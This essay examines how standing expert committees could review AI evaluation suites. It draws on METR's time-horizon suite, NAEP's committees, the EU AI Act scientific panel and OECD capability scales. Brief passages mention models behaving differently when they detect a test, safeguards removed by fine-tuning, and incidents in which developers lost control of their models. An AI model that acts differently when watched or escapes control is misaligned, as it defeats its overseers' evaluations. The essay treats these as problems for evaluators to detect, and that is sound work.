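# Standing expert review of AI evaluation suites as models change

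## What is reviewed, and what the review takes for granted

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how safely it behaves. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and governments and independent groups run their own. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) note in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already built their safety frameworks around evaluation results, and that the European Union's AI Act requires providers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. In standing expert review, a lasting group of outside experts repeatedly examines these evaluations as both the tests and the models change.

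The tests used to evaluate AI models need checking themselves. The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) summarises a review in which the European Commission's in-house researchers examined about 110 studies. They found that many benchmarks (published test sets) fail to measure what they are said to measure, or lack a clear definition of it. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, put draft guidance out for comment with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

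### What a suite contains

An evaluation suite is a set of tasks, each a single scored problem, with scoring rules and instructions for running them. A well-documented example comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the suite with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering and machine learning. One of the easiest, identifying which of four file names belongs to a shell script, takes a person three seconds. A one-minute task asks for a simple fact from Wikipedia. A 56-minute task involves working out from example files how to convert data between two formats, then writing the script. An eight-hour task involves rewriting part of a program that tests trading strategies, with the aim of making it thirty times faster. METR's web page of measurements,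 *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because anyone could split up the work.

METR scores these tasks automatically and reduces every outcome to success or failure. Where a task yields a graded score, METR bases the threshold for success on human performance. For seven eight-hour research tasks, the threshold is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. Automatic scoring is cheap and consistent, but it favours tasks that a machine can mark. *Best Practice*, guidance from nine countries and the European Union issued through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns evaluators about this and asks them to check a sample of automated scores against human judgements.

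The harness is the software around a model during a test: prompts, tools, memory and limits on time or cost. It affects the score. When METR moved from its own test software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework, Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks under both. METR (2026) reports that two of the five, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under Vivaria, and that it could not explain why.

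Human comparison data give the scores a scale. Kwa and colleagues collected over 800 attempts by skilled professionals, totaling 2,529 hours of work, and used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks. Estimates are more common for harder tasks. In the enlarged suite of 228 tasks that METR adopted in January 2026, METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The times also depend on who did the work. On a small set of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so a "two-hour task" in the suite means two hours for a competent newcomer.

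From these ingredients METR computes the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times people on each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts, runs the model several times on every task, and fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve, here falling from near 1 to near 0) of the chance of success against the logarithm of task length:

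$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the value we estimate from the fit. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and the formula gives one half, so $h$ is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average $\beta$ on its suite at roughly 0.6, with task length measured in doublings. At that value, a model with a two-hour horizon has about a 35% chance of completing a four-hour task and reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. This fits Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

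The time horizon is easily mistaken for how long an AI system works on its own, or for the longest task it can finish. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* introduces it in the second way before giving the proper method, but o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes and still solved several tasks of over four hours. Equal multiples on the scale also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data with a flexible curve and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI systems. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

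### Capability and safety

The time horizon is a capability measure. Paskov and colleagues define capability as how a model *could* behave in real use and alignment as how it *would* behave. Safety evaluations mostly concern alignment and the protections that developers build around a model. The International Network lists several kinds that differ from ordinary capability tests. In safeguard testing, people attack the model to find ways past its protections. Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in certain ways. Uplift studies, which fall somewhere between capability and safety evaluations, measure how much better people do at something with an AI system than with, say, an internet search. A test's subject matter does not determine which kind it is. For example, a test of whether a model can break into a computer network is a capability evaluation even if people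 run it out of concern for safety.

Capability and propensity evaluations go wrong in different ways. A capability evaluator tries to draw out the model's best performance by tuning prompts, allowing more reasoning, or sometimes switching safeguards off. A low score may mean only that the evaluator did this badly. In a propensity evaluation, a good score may be misleading, because a model may behave differently when cues in the prompt suggest a test. The International Network cautions that a model can be aware of the test without saying so. A safety result can also be accurate but cover too little. Paskov and colleagues give the case of Llama 3, which Meta tested for its willingness to comply with harmful requests. Users can cheaply remove that model's safeguards by further training, and Meta's test did not cover the model in that condition.

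### Suite, result, organisation

Criticism of an evaluation may concern the suite, a result obtained with it, or the organisation that runs it. People often fail to distinguish these criticisms, but each needs its own evidence.

To review a suite, experts read the tasks, try the scoring rules and ask where the human completion times came from. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* is mainly about METR's suite, and calls the tasks contrived and the human sample exceedingly small and biased. METR has conceded part of the first criticism from the start, and lists ways its tasks differ from real work. For instance, none of the tasks involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes.

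A result is a claim about one model, under one harness, at one date. To review it, a reviewer needs the full logs, the model version, the company that served the model, the version of the test code and all the settings, which the International Network asks evaluators to keep. The reviewer also needs to check how the figure was calculated from the runs. Nguyen and Fithian review results, since they leave METR's tasks and timings as they are and re-estimate the horizons. A figure can be wrong even when the tasks are sound. In March 2026 METR corrected a regularisation mistake, an error in its curve fitting, that had affected its published measurements and that reviewers could not have found by reading the tasks.

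Reviewing the organisation means asking about its money, access, competence and choices about what to publish. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR is funded mainly by private philanthropy and gets free computing credits, though no money, from the major AI companies in exchange for helping to test their models. A reviewer would want to know what happens to those credits after an unwelcome finding. The review would also examine coverage. METR says its published horizons are not a complete record of the most capable models, and in mid-2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published horizon. Limited staff time may fully explain these gaps, but a reader cannot tell from the chart whether it does.

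### Reviewing once and reviewing repeatedly

Scientific peer review normally happens once, when referees read a finished manuscript and ask for changes. An evaluation suite that keeps changing after publication therefore goes unreviewed for most of the time it is in use, and a favourable report on its first version is little evidence about later ones. After the original paper of March 2025, METR added models to its chart more than a dozen times and replaced or revised a large part of the tasks in January 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026.

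A standing committee is an expert group with a continuing mandate and rotating members that reviews the same suite or programme repeatedly. It can check whether anyone fixed the faults it found last time, and whether a test that has kept its name is still the same test. Paskov and colleagues come close to proposing such a committee with their taskforce, a vetted body of independent researchers that would maintain and update evaluation standards from within the institutions of the EU AI Act. They argue that fixed standards could do harm in such a young field, and that benchmarks become less reliable as their contents leak into training data. Maintaining general standards is different from repeatedly reviewing one suite, but the case for a body that outlasts any single version of a test applies to both.

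### Five things that have to hold still

Repeated review is worthwhile only if this year's findings are relevant to next year's test. Their relevance depends on five assumptions that reviewers of school tests can often leave unstated, but reviewers of AI tests cannot.

1. The construct keeps its meaning. The construct is the ability or tendency that the makers of a suite want it to measure, and a committee that approves "time horizon" approves a particular reading of the phrase. METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limitations, observes that all its tasks are self-contained while most months-long human work requires collaboration, so a horizon of months might not mean what a horizon of hours meant.

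2. Old and new tasks can be linked. A trend, meaning a series of results over time, should show change in the systems and not in the test, and evaluators can check this with a bridge study that runs both versions side by side. When METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, its estimate of how fast the horizon had doubled since 2023 went from every 165 days to every 131, and METR thought it likely that the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

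3. The suite has headroom, the gap between the best current result and the hardest level it can still measure. Without headroom a suite reaches saturation, the state in which the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. As Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains, METR brackets a model's ability between tasks it can solve and tasks it cannot, and the upper bracket goes missing when the model solves some of the hardest tasks too. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

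4. The tasks stay unseen. Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data, and it lets a model score by recall. Secrecy before the test is not quite enough, because a model with internet access may look the answers up while the test is running. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes one precaution, a US government programme that tests models on data they have had no chance to see.

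5. The tested system and the test conditions stay the same until someone uses the review. A model's name is weak evidence of this. The International Network warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for example because one of them has compressed it to save computing power.

METR's record shows how soon an assumption can fail. At the end of January 2026, METR enlarged its suite and doubled the number of long tasks, partly to regain headroom. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already calls the enlarged suite nearly saturated. By May, METR had put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

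### The mismatch in pace

METR takes at least one to two weeks to run a single time-horizon evaluation, and expert review by outsiders takes longer. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation inside Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models that year, one in July, one in August–September and one in September–October. If the eleven weeks ran up to publication, at least one of those runs ended during the investigation. Public releases are almost as frequent. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Even weekly commentary can fall behind. thezvi's *AI #196*, a newsletter written after a holiday that November, had yet to cover what OpenAI's new Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 could do.

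A committee of outside experts takes months or years to find members, read tasks, argue, write and wait for a reply, while the leading model may change within weeks. By the time the committee gives its verdict, the results it reviewed may come from a model that no longer leads, and the suite may have lost the headroom it had when the review began.

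## How a standing committee is set up

Appointing the committee before anyone needs its verdict can shorten that delay. Members who already know a suite and have signed its confidentiality terms can start reading tasks on the day a new version arrives. The organizers have to decide what the committee may review, who appoints it, who sits on it and for how long, whether members see unpublished tasks, which outside interests disqualify them, and whether anyone must follow their advice. American school testing programs have decades of experience with these choices, which AI institutions mostly lack.

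The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which began in the late 1960s, tests samples of pupils in subjects such as reading and mathematics. It reports results for the country, the states and some large urban districts, but never for individual pupils or schools. Its main purpose is to show change over time, so its makers face the same difficulty as the makers of a lasting AI evaluation suite. They must keep the test the same to measure change, but also revise it to keep it relevant.

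### Who does what in NAEP

Two public bodies run NAEP. The National Assessment Governing Board, which Congress created in 1988, decides what the test covers. For each subject it adopts a framework, a document that lays out the knowledge and skills to test and gives sample questions. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a federal statistical agency, turns the frameworks into tests and hires contractors to write the tasks. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (Shepard, 2022) describes how the Board keeps the frameworks under review. A few Board members form an Assessment Development Committee, which asks subject experts whether a framework is out of date and recommends minor or major changes to the full Board.

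Outside advisers do much of the remaining work. NCES's *National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) 2025 Long-Term Trend (LTT) Clearance Package* (2024) lists eleven advisory groups with their members' affiliations. The Design and Analysis Committee consists of thirteen academics who advise NCES on designing the assessment and analysing the results.

The Validity Studies Panel looks at the programme as a whole. The American Institutes for Research, a research organisation under contract to NCES, formed it in 1995 to review NAEP's plans and products and identify technical problems worth studying. Its members write papers on the problems they think matter most, and the papers can be blunt. In a paper written at the panel's request, Lorrie Shepard, an education researcher and panel member, argues that leaving the mathematics framework unchanged in the early 2010s may have been a scientific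 mistake.

A standing committee for each subject reads the tasks most closely, one at a time. In 2024 the mathematics committee had fifteen members: seven from universities, six from schools and two from state education departments. The members from schools can tell when a ten-year-old would misread a question, which a statistician might not notice.

### One task from draft to release

NCES's *NAEP Item Development Process*, a web page online in 2008, describes the steps that a fractions question for fourth-grade pupils, who are nine or ten, would go through.

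The Board first approves a framework and specifications that call for the question. A contractor then writes it as part of a pool with more than twice as many tasks as the test needs, so that reviewers can reject many of them. The mathematics standing committee reviews the question, and then the states do. The contractor revises it, and the Board's Assessment Development Committee decides whether it may go to a field test, a trial run with pupils. NCES revises the question again based on the pupils' answers and sends it through the same reviews a second time. NCES and the Board approve the final test. After the real assessment, analysts check the statistics again and, in rare cases, drop a question. NCES publishes some of the surviving questions and keeps the rest secret so that it can reuse them.

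The standing committee therefore reads the fractions question twice, the second time with evidence of how pupils answered it. It can do this only because its members see secret material. Its advice is not binding, but the question cannot reach pupils without the Board's approval, so the Board can ask for the committee's view when deciding whether to approve it.

An AI suite could follow the same order, with trial runs of several models in place of the field test. This is an inference from school practice. Unlike schools, an AI suite has the problem that running a closed model on draft tasks usually means sending the tasks to the developer's servers.

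The mathematics committee's mandate has one large gap. The committee can say that a fractions question is badly worded, but NCES does not ask it whether the framework puts too much weight on fractions. In 1992 a National Academy of Education panel, in an evaluation for Congress, recommended standing committees that would follow a subject from the framework to the reporting of results. NCES created the committees but confined them to the stage at which tasks are written and reviewed. Expert reports in 2012 and 2022 called for a wider role.

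### Why Ho prefers standing committees

The usual alternative for revising a framework is a commissioned panel of experts, which the Governing Board appoints for that one job and then dissolves. Andrew Ho argues in *Measuring Change in a Changing World* (2022) that such panels suit "revolution" better than evolution. Ho, who studies educational measurement at Harvard, sat on the Board from 2012 to 2020 and wrote the paper for it.

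Ho expects a panel to want substantial revision even where the subject has changed only a little. He argues that experts join a panel only if the job interests them, and that scholars who write a document tend to organise it around what is new. In his view, the Board's policy adds to this because it dates from 2002, when the Board was mainly creating frameworks, and still doesn't distinguish clearly enough between an update and a fresh start.

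A standing committee would meet the Board regularly and could propose small revisions for every round of testing. Members would develop shared norms and learn how the assessment works. Ho wants their terms to overlap so that someone always remembers why the committee made a particular choice. He also expects the committee to improve communication between the Board, which sets the content, and NCES, which builds the test.

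Ho would replace panels with standing committees in every established subject that NAEP tests at least every four years. He would keep panels for new subjects and for subjects tested so rarely that what pupils learn may have changed too much between tests. One of his examples is Technology and Engineering Literacy. Even there, a standing committee would advise the Board on whether the subject needed a relaunch.

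Sharyn Rosenberg, a senior member of the Board's staff, suggested a compromise in which panels keep writing new frameworks but NCES introduces them gradually. Ho thinks this is better than a sudden switch. However, the panel would still have written an ambitious document, and its readers might find the changes jarring however slowly NCES introduced them.

Ho reasons from incentives and does not examine how far past panels went. Shepard's paper describes less change than Ho's argument would suggest. Since the 1990s the Board has only occasionally changed a framework so much that it had to begin a new trend, as it did for twelfth-grade mathematics in 2005 and for science in 2009. Either the panels were less ambitious than Ho fears, or the Board and NCES held them back. The expert support for Ho's view is also less independent than it looks, since he coauthored both the 2012 and the 2022 reports.

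Ho thinks that a subject tested at least every four years shouldn't need a relaunch, because its content changes little in that time. This reasoning is weaker for AI. METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, ten months after the original paper, and more than half of the resulting tasks were new or updated. A committee for that suite would have to judge whether a change was small by how much the tasks and models had changed, rather than by how much time had passed.

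The other premise is that the meaning of scores can safely change over the years. Ho accepts this because nobody uses NAEP to make decisions about individual pupils. AI developers do use evaluation results to make decisions about individual models, so a gradual change in what a score means could do more harm.

### Entrenchment and narrow expertise

Members of a standing committee can become entrenched. Of the seventeen people on the Validity Studies Panel in October 2022, fourteen were still on it in June 2024. By then two of them, Derek Briggs and Richard Durán, also sat on the Design and Analysis Committee, so they advised on NAEP's design while belonging to the panel that reviews it. In 2022 two panel members worked for the American Institutes for Research, which convenes the panel. Low turnover over twenty months is not alarming in itself, but Ho sets no limit on reappointment, so a committee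 with overlapping terms could keep mostly the same people for decades.

Shepard supports standing committees and gives more attention to what could go wrong. She does not want a framework to change at the "whim" of a committee's members. They should have to show from several kinds of evidence, such as research, professional standards and state tests, that the subject itself is changing. She suggests they could send the Board a memo on their findings every two years. NCES and the Board would have to pay to collect this evidence continuously. In the past, the Board gathered much of it only after deciding to write a new framework.

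The Board would still approve every revision, but would match the scrutiny to the size of the change. New kinds of question that fit an existing framework would need little scrutiny. For a medium-sized revision, the Board might add members to the committee and ask outsiders to review the proposal. This would also broaden the committee's expertise, because the people who know a test best may not know where its subject is going. If a committee proposed a real change in what the test measures, the Board could still appoint a full panel. Ho disagrees with this last point, at least for reading and mathematics, which he thinks should never be relaunched abruptly.

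Shepard's most serious caution is that a series of small changes can hide a large one. Her main example of a test falling behind its subject involves the Common Core, school standards that appeared in 2010 and influenced most states. States that followed them gave fourth-grade pupils more work on numbers and much less on data. The standards became politically toxic, and the Board stayed out of the dispute and did not change its mathematics framework.

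In a 2019 study for NCES, Enis Dogan recalculated the 2017 NAEP mathematics results of nine urban districts, giving each topic the weight it had in the district's state test. All nine fourth-grade averages rose, by 1.1 to 4.6 points on a 500-point scale. Shepard calls this striking though not definitive evidence that NAEP had been missing progress.

The episode is evidence against waiting too long, but not clearly against standing committees, since none of them had authority over the framework. Shepard believes a mathematics committee with that authority could have proposed the change several rounds earlier. She also suggests regular monitoring might have helped the Board consider the research separately from the politics. That may be optimistic, because the Board would still have had to approve the proposal, and the politics would have been just as bad.

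A committee that reviews AI evaluations could fall behind in a similar way. Software engineers might spend years improving a suite of self-contained coding tasks while an ability the suite leaves out, such as working with other agents, comes to matter most. Even if each revision were sensible, the suite as a whole would still measure the wrong thing.

### AI bodies that issue general guidance

NAEP's mathematics committee reads the same programme's tasks round after round. None of the main AI bodies that advise on evaluation has a comparable committee, and two of them mostly write guidance for general use.

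NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2023, and it brought together more than 280 organisations. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, called for new members and organised its work into six task groups:

- The testing, evaluation, verification and validation group writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST passes on to private standards bodies.
- The evaluation and measurement methods group looks for gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation.
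- The annotation group helps to build a tool kit for assessing AI risks and impacts in ARIA, a NIST evaluation programme.
- The documentation group writes templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- The BENGAL group works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on weaknesses of language models such as misinformation and leaks of sensitive information.
- The chemical and biological security group, which NIST is restarting, shares approaches to measurement in that field.

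Organisations become members by signing a research agreement with NIST. Any organisation with relevant technical capabilities can apply, and NIST takes complete applications first come, first served. This is a reasonable way to gather people to write a common template, but it would be a poor way to choose reviewers because it doesn't balance their expertise or keep out companies whose models the test will measure. The annotation group comes closest to working on one programme, but its job is to help build ARIA's tools, and NIST has not asked it to review them repeatedly.

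The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are governments, began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI, the AI centre within NIST, hosted the members and people from industry in San Diego in December 2025. The Network published a list of open questions and its first agreed practices the following February. NIST says CAISI will continue to advocate for US interests in these discussions. A delegate with that duty has a different role from a NAEP adviser, who does not represent a government.

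In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first full guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring. It doesn't cover how to build an evaluation, how to interpret the results, or the special problems of testing agents, which are AI systems that use tools and carry out long tasks. METR's suite is therefore mostly outside its scope, although the Network says that many of the practices it recommends also apply to agents.

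The Network tells evaluators who are choosing a suite to write down what it is supposed to measure, check whether its difficulty suits their purpose, and inspect the tasks by hand where possible. These checks are much of what a standing committee would do. But each evaluator has to do them alone, so ten evaluators who use the same suite may repeat the same work, and nobody is responsible for rechecking the suite when it changes.

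Outside evaluators also can't inspect tasks that are kept private. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, summarises a paper on this by the Canadian institute in the Network. The Canadian paper favours openness in general but would withhold sensitive material, such as datasets on biological or cyber threats, to prevent misuse and avoid contamination. A small committee with confidential access may be the only practical form of outside review for such suites.

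### The EU's scientific panel

The scientific panel under the EU's AI Act is much closer in structure to a standing committee. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and can warn the Office about risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 experts, whom the Commission appoints after a public call. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms.

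The European Commission took almost a year to recruit its AI Scientific Panel. It opened the search on 16 June 2025 (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025) and announced the 60 appointments on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). A developer releasing models as far apart as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would have released four more in that time.

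All members' terms end at the same time, and anyone who replaces a departing member serves only the rest of that member's term. The Commission could therefore replace every member in 2028, which Ho's overlapping terms would prevent. It can avoid this by renewing enough members, but the regulation doesn't require it to.

National quotas also shape the membership. The Commission must normally appoint one to three nationals of each member state, and at least four-fifths of the panel must come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, reports in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that national governments pressed for the quotas. He doubted that every small country could supply a specialist in advanced AI. He wanted people who had tested models from outside the leading companies, and complained that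 earlier EU expert groups had contained only generalists.

The European Commission has since published the members' names. The panel includes people from all 27 member states, and eleven seats went to people from countries outside the quota group. The Commission says the panel's expertise includes capability evaluation and cyber offence. It may well have found the specialists Zenner wanted, but nationality clearly constrained its choice.

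European Commission conflict-of-interest rules bar panel members from working for a provider of AI models or systems, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must publicly declare other relevant interests, including those of close relatives, and update the declaration when something changes. The ban does not cover people who work for organisations that build evaluations. They could sit on the panel and declare the interest, but the secretariat would have to keep them out of reviews of their own organisation's suite.

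Confidential material is much harder for the panel to get than for NAEP's subject committees, which routinely see secret tasks. To request information from a developer, the member leading the work needs the backing of a third of the panel, which is 20 people when all the seats are full. The AI Office then has two weeks from when it considers the request complete to decide whether it is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees and the Commission obtains the material, only the lead member and the assigned contributors may see it, for a limited time. These rules protect trade secrets, but they would be cumbersome for a group that had to look at new tasks every few weeks.

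The panel's advice does not bind the AI Office, but a majority of members can force a decision by voting for a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model. The Office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to act or close the matter. Less formal advice can also have effects. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office then followed the experts' advice and sent Anthropic and OpenAI requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The incidents were already public, so the Office might have done this anyway.

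The work of the AI Act scientific panel does not include repeated review of a suite. Its legal duties include helping to develop evaluation methods and benchmarks, but the regulation doesn't assign it a particular suite. It also meets too rarely for members to read a suite's tasks together. Its second regular meeting was on 23 November, almost six months after the appointments, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

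### The taskforce proposal and what became of it

Paskov and colleagues had proposed a taskforce with more specific duties. It would update its standards, perhaps every twelve months, approve outside evaluators, and periodically check that they were still fit for the work. It would also audit the methods and results of evaluations before and after a model's release. These audits are the closest that any of these AI proposals or bodies comes to standing review of a suite.

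They suggested placing the taskforce in either the scientific panel, which would exclude people from industry, or the AI Act's Advisory Forum, a broader group that could include them and could set up standing subgroups. In either place, they wanted developers to commit to giving the taskforce deep access, including to a model's internal workings, to versions without safeguards, and to training data or descriptions of it.

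Paskov and colleagues warned that the taskforce might not match industry salaries, and that limits on hiring people with industry ties would shrink the pool of candidates further. They also warned that conflict-of-interest checks and the need for consensus could make it too slow, and that even a working taskforce could give people a false sense that the risks were under control. The scientific panel took a year to recruit, which suggests that they were right to worry about speed.

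In June 2026 the Commission set up both bodies that could house the taskforce, but its announcement doesn't mention a taskforce in either. Some of the proposed work has gone ahead separately. The AI Office held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be, and published the workshop's report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. For cyber risks, the Office has turned to contractors. According to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, the consulting firms Capgemini and Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory will develop evaluation tools for the Office and carry out assessments on request. The hope is that private firms can update the tests faster than public bodies could alone.

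A consortium that both builds the tools and runs the assessments needs someone else to check its work, and the scientific panel has members who could do it. The regulation allows them to start work on their own initiative. However, the Commission pays panel members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so without a request they would be reviewing the suite unpaid.

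## Multi-year work plans and interim updates

Outside experts can review a suite promptly only if they have kept the time free and someone has set aside money to pay them. Organisers can arrange both by publishing a work plan that covers several years. A full plan lists the subjects, the dates for running and revising the tests, the budget, and when experts will review the programme. It leaves open what the experts will find and whether the tests will need revising. In AI, organisers also cannot know which models will exist at the time of each review.

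### NAEP's schedule and ten-year rule

The National Assessment Governing Board publishes a schedule of the subjects NAEP will test in the coming years and plans its work on new frameworks around that schedule. Its *Assessment Framework Development* policy, adopted in March 2022, requires the Board's Assessment Development Committee to review each framework already in use at least once every ten years.

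In each review, the committee must explain how a change could damage the trend. The Board may then decide that the framework needs no revision or only a minor update (clarifications and corrections that do not affect the construct). For a larger revision, the Board must convene a panel.

The Board first writes the panel's instructions, which must address whether keeping the trend takes priority over other aims. A Steering Panel, normally of up to 30 people, agrees on the general direction. Some of its members, normally up to 20, stay on as the Development Panel and draft the new framework. A fifth of the Steering Panel must be current classroom teachers. Technical advisers answer questions throughout, the public comments on a draft, and the full Board decides on the final text. In choosing when to introduce the new framework, the Board may consider the test schedule, the cost and the chances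 of continuing the trend.

Ten years is a maximum, and the committee can recommend an earlier revision if schooling changes greatly. The policy doesn't define how great the change has to be, so an earlier revision depends largely on the committee's willingness to recommend one. A clause like this might not have made the Board act in the Common Core dispute, for example.

Ten years would be far too long for an AI suite, given that METR overhauled its own after ten months. With a much shorter interval, two parts of the rule should transfer well, though this is an inference from school practice. Because the rule sets a maximum interval, nobody has to prove that something is wrong before a review can take place. The rule also requires the Board to consider the trend before the panel starts writing, when nobody is yet attached to a draft.

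The Board's definition of a minor update would work less well for AI suites. It might have classed METR's enlargement of its suite as minor, because METR meant the new suite to measure the same thing as the old one. Yet with the enlarged suite, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth. A committee for an AI suite would do better to call a change minor only after checking that the results stay roughly the same.

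### The OECD's scale of human abilities

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to find a measure of AI that will seldom need revision. Its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes nine scales that compare AI with human abilities, including language, vision, social interaction and creativity.

Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information the way Google Search does. At level 5, AI would match every aspect of the human ability. The OECD rates AI at the highest level where the state of the art is robust and reliable. The rating describes the field as a whole, so a particular product may fall short of it.

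Experts rate AI by matching published evidence to the levels. The middle levels often have standard benchmarks. The higher levels may have no adequate test, so the experts estimate AI's performance from whatever other evidence they can find, such as competitions or studies of single systems.

The OECD spent five years on this work. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped develop the scales. In late 2024, 25 researchers from AI, psychology and education reviewed them, some judging the whole framework and others only the scales in their own field. The OECD finalised the ratings in November 2024 and published the indicators as a beta version in June 2025, so the ratings were seven months old when they appeared.

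The OECD also published a plan for keeping the indicators current:

- **Regular updates.** Staff would track new results on the benchmarks linked to the scales, look for new benchmarks, and have outside researchers check the revised ratings. The OECD planned to work out the method during 2025 and carry out the first update at the beginning of 2026.
- **A repository.** The OECD wanted to maintain a collection of performance measures, but set no date for it.
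- **An expert survey.** A panel recruited in 2025 would answer monthly questions from 2026 about abilities that public benchmarks miss. The model is a panel of economists at the University of Chicago.
- **Forecasts of breakthroughs.** Expert groups would read major research plans to work out which missing abilities might come next, with a first attempt in 2026.
- **New tests.** A workshop in 2026 would discuss which levels most need better tests, and development would start in 2027.

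The plan sensibly combines a monthly survey with years of test development. But it gives a date only for the first update and sets no interval for later ones. It also has no equivalent of NAEP's ten-year rule, so the OECD could put off reviewing the scales themselves indefinitely.

#### Does the scale stay fixed?

The OECD argues that its framework will remain useful until AI surpasses the full range of human performance, because human abilities are "relatively fixed over time". It contrasts its framework with those that use benchmark scores alone, which rapid progress in AI can make outdated.

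The argument is right about the top of the scale. A new model can saturate a benchmark without changing what counts as human conversation, so a committee could probably keep the description of level 5 unchanged for several years.

The lower levels are less stable because the OECD ordered them by how difficult the tasks are for AI, and that order can change. The scales assume that AI at one level can also do everything below it, but the OECD expects AI to keep advancing unevenly. If a new kind of model could do many level 4 tasks but still failed at some of level 3, the OECD would have to either rate it at level 2, which would hide the progress, or change the scale by rearranging the levels.

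Comparing AI with humans also requires choosing which humans. The OECD acknowledges that some of its scales use average human performance and others use expert performance, and lists this as a point to clarify. The choice can matter a great deal, as the gap between METR's contractors and the code's maintainers showed.

Even a stable scale would need new tests, because experts' estimates become less satisfactory as AI approaches the higher levels. This is presumably why the OECD wants to develop tests for those levels. The ratings also need frequent review, because a rating from November 2024 can't be applied to a model from 2026. The OECD may also extend the scales to cover things that AI can do and people cannot, and human abilities would be of little help in defining those levels.

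The OECD's claim therefore holds best for the definitions of what the scales are meant to measure. A work plan could allow several years between reviews of those definitions, as NAEP does with its frameworks, but the ratings and the tests behind them would need review much more often.

### Why the International AI Safety Report added updates

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on general-purpose AI for policymakers. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first edition came out in January 2025, shortly before an AI summit in Paris, and a new edition was planned for each year.

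*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explains why the annual report was judged too slow and a shorter Key Update was published by October. In January, reasoning models, which developers train through trial and reward to work through a problem before answering, were new and their implications were uncertain. By October, developers were training all major general-purpose models this way.

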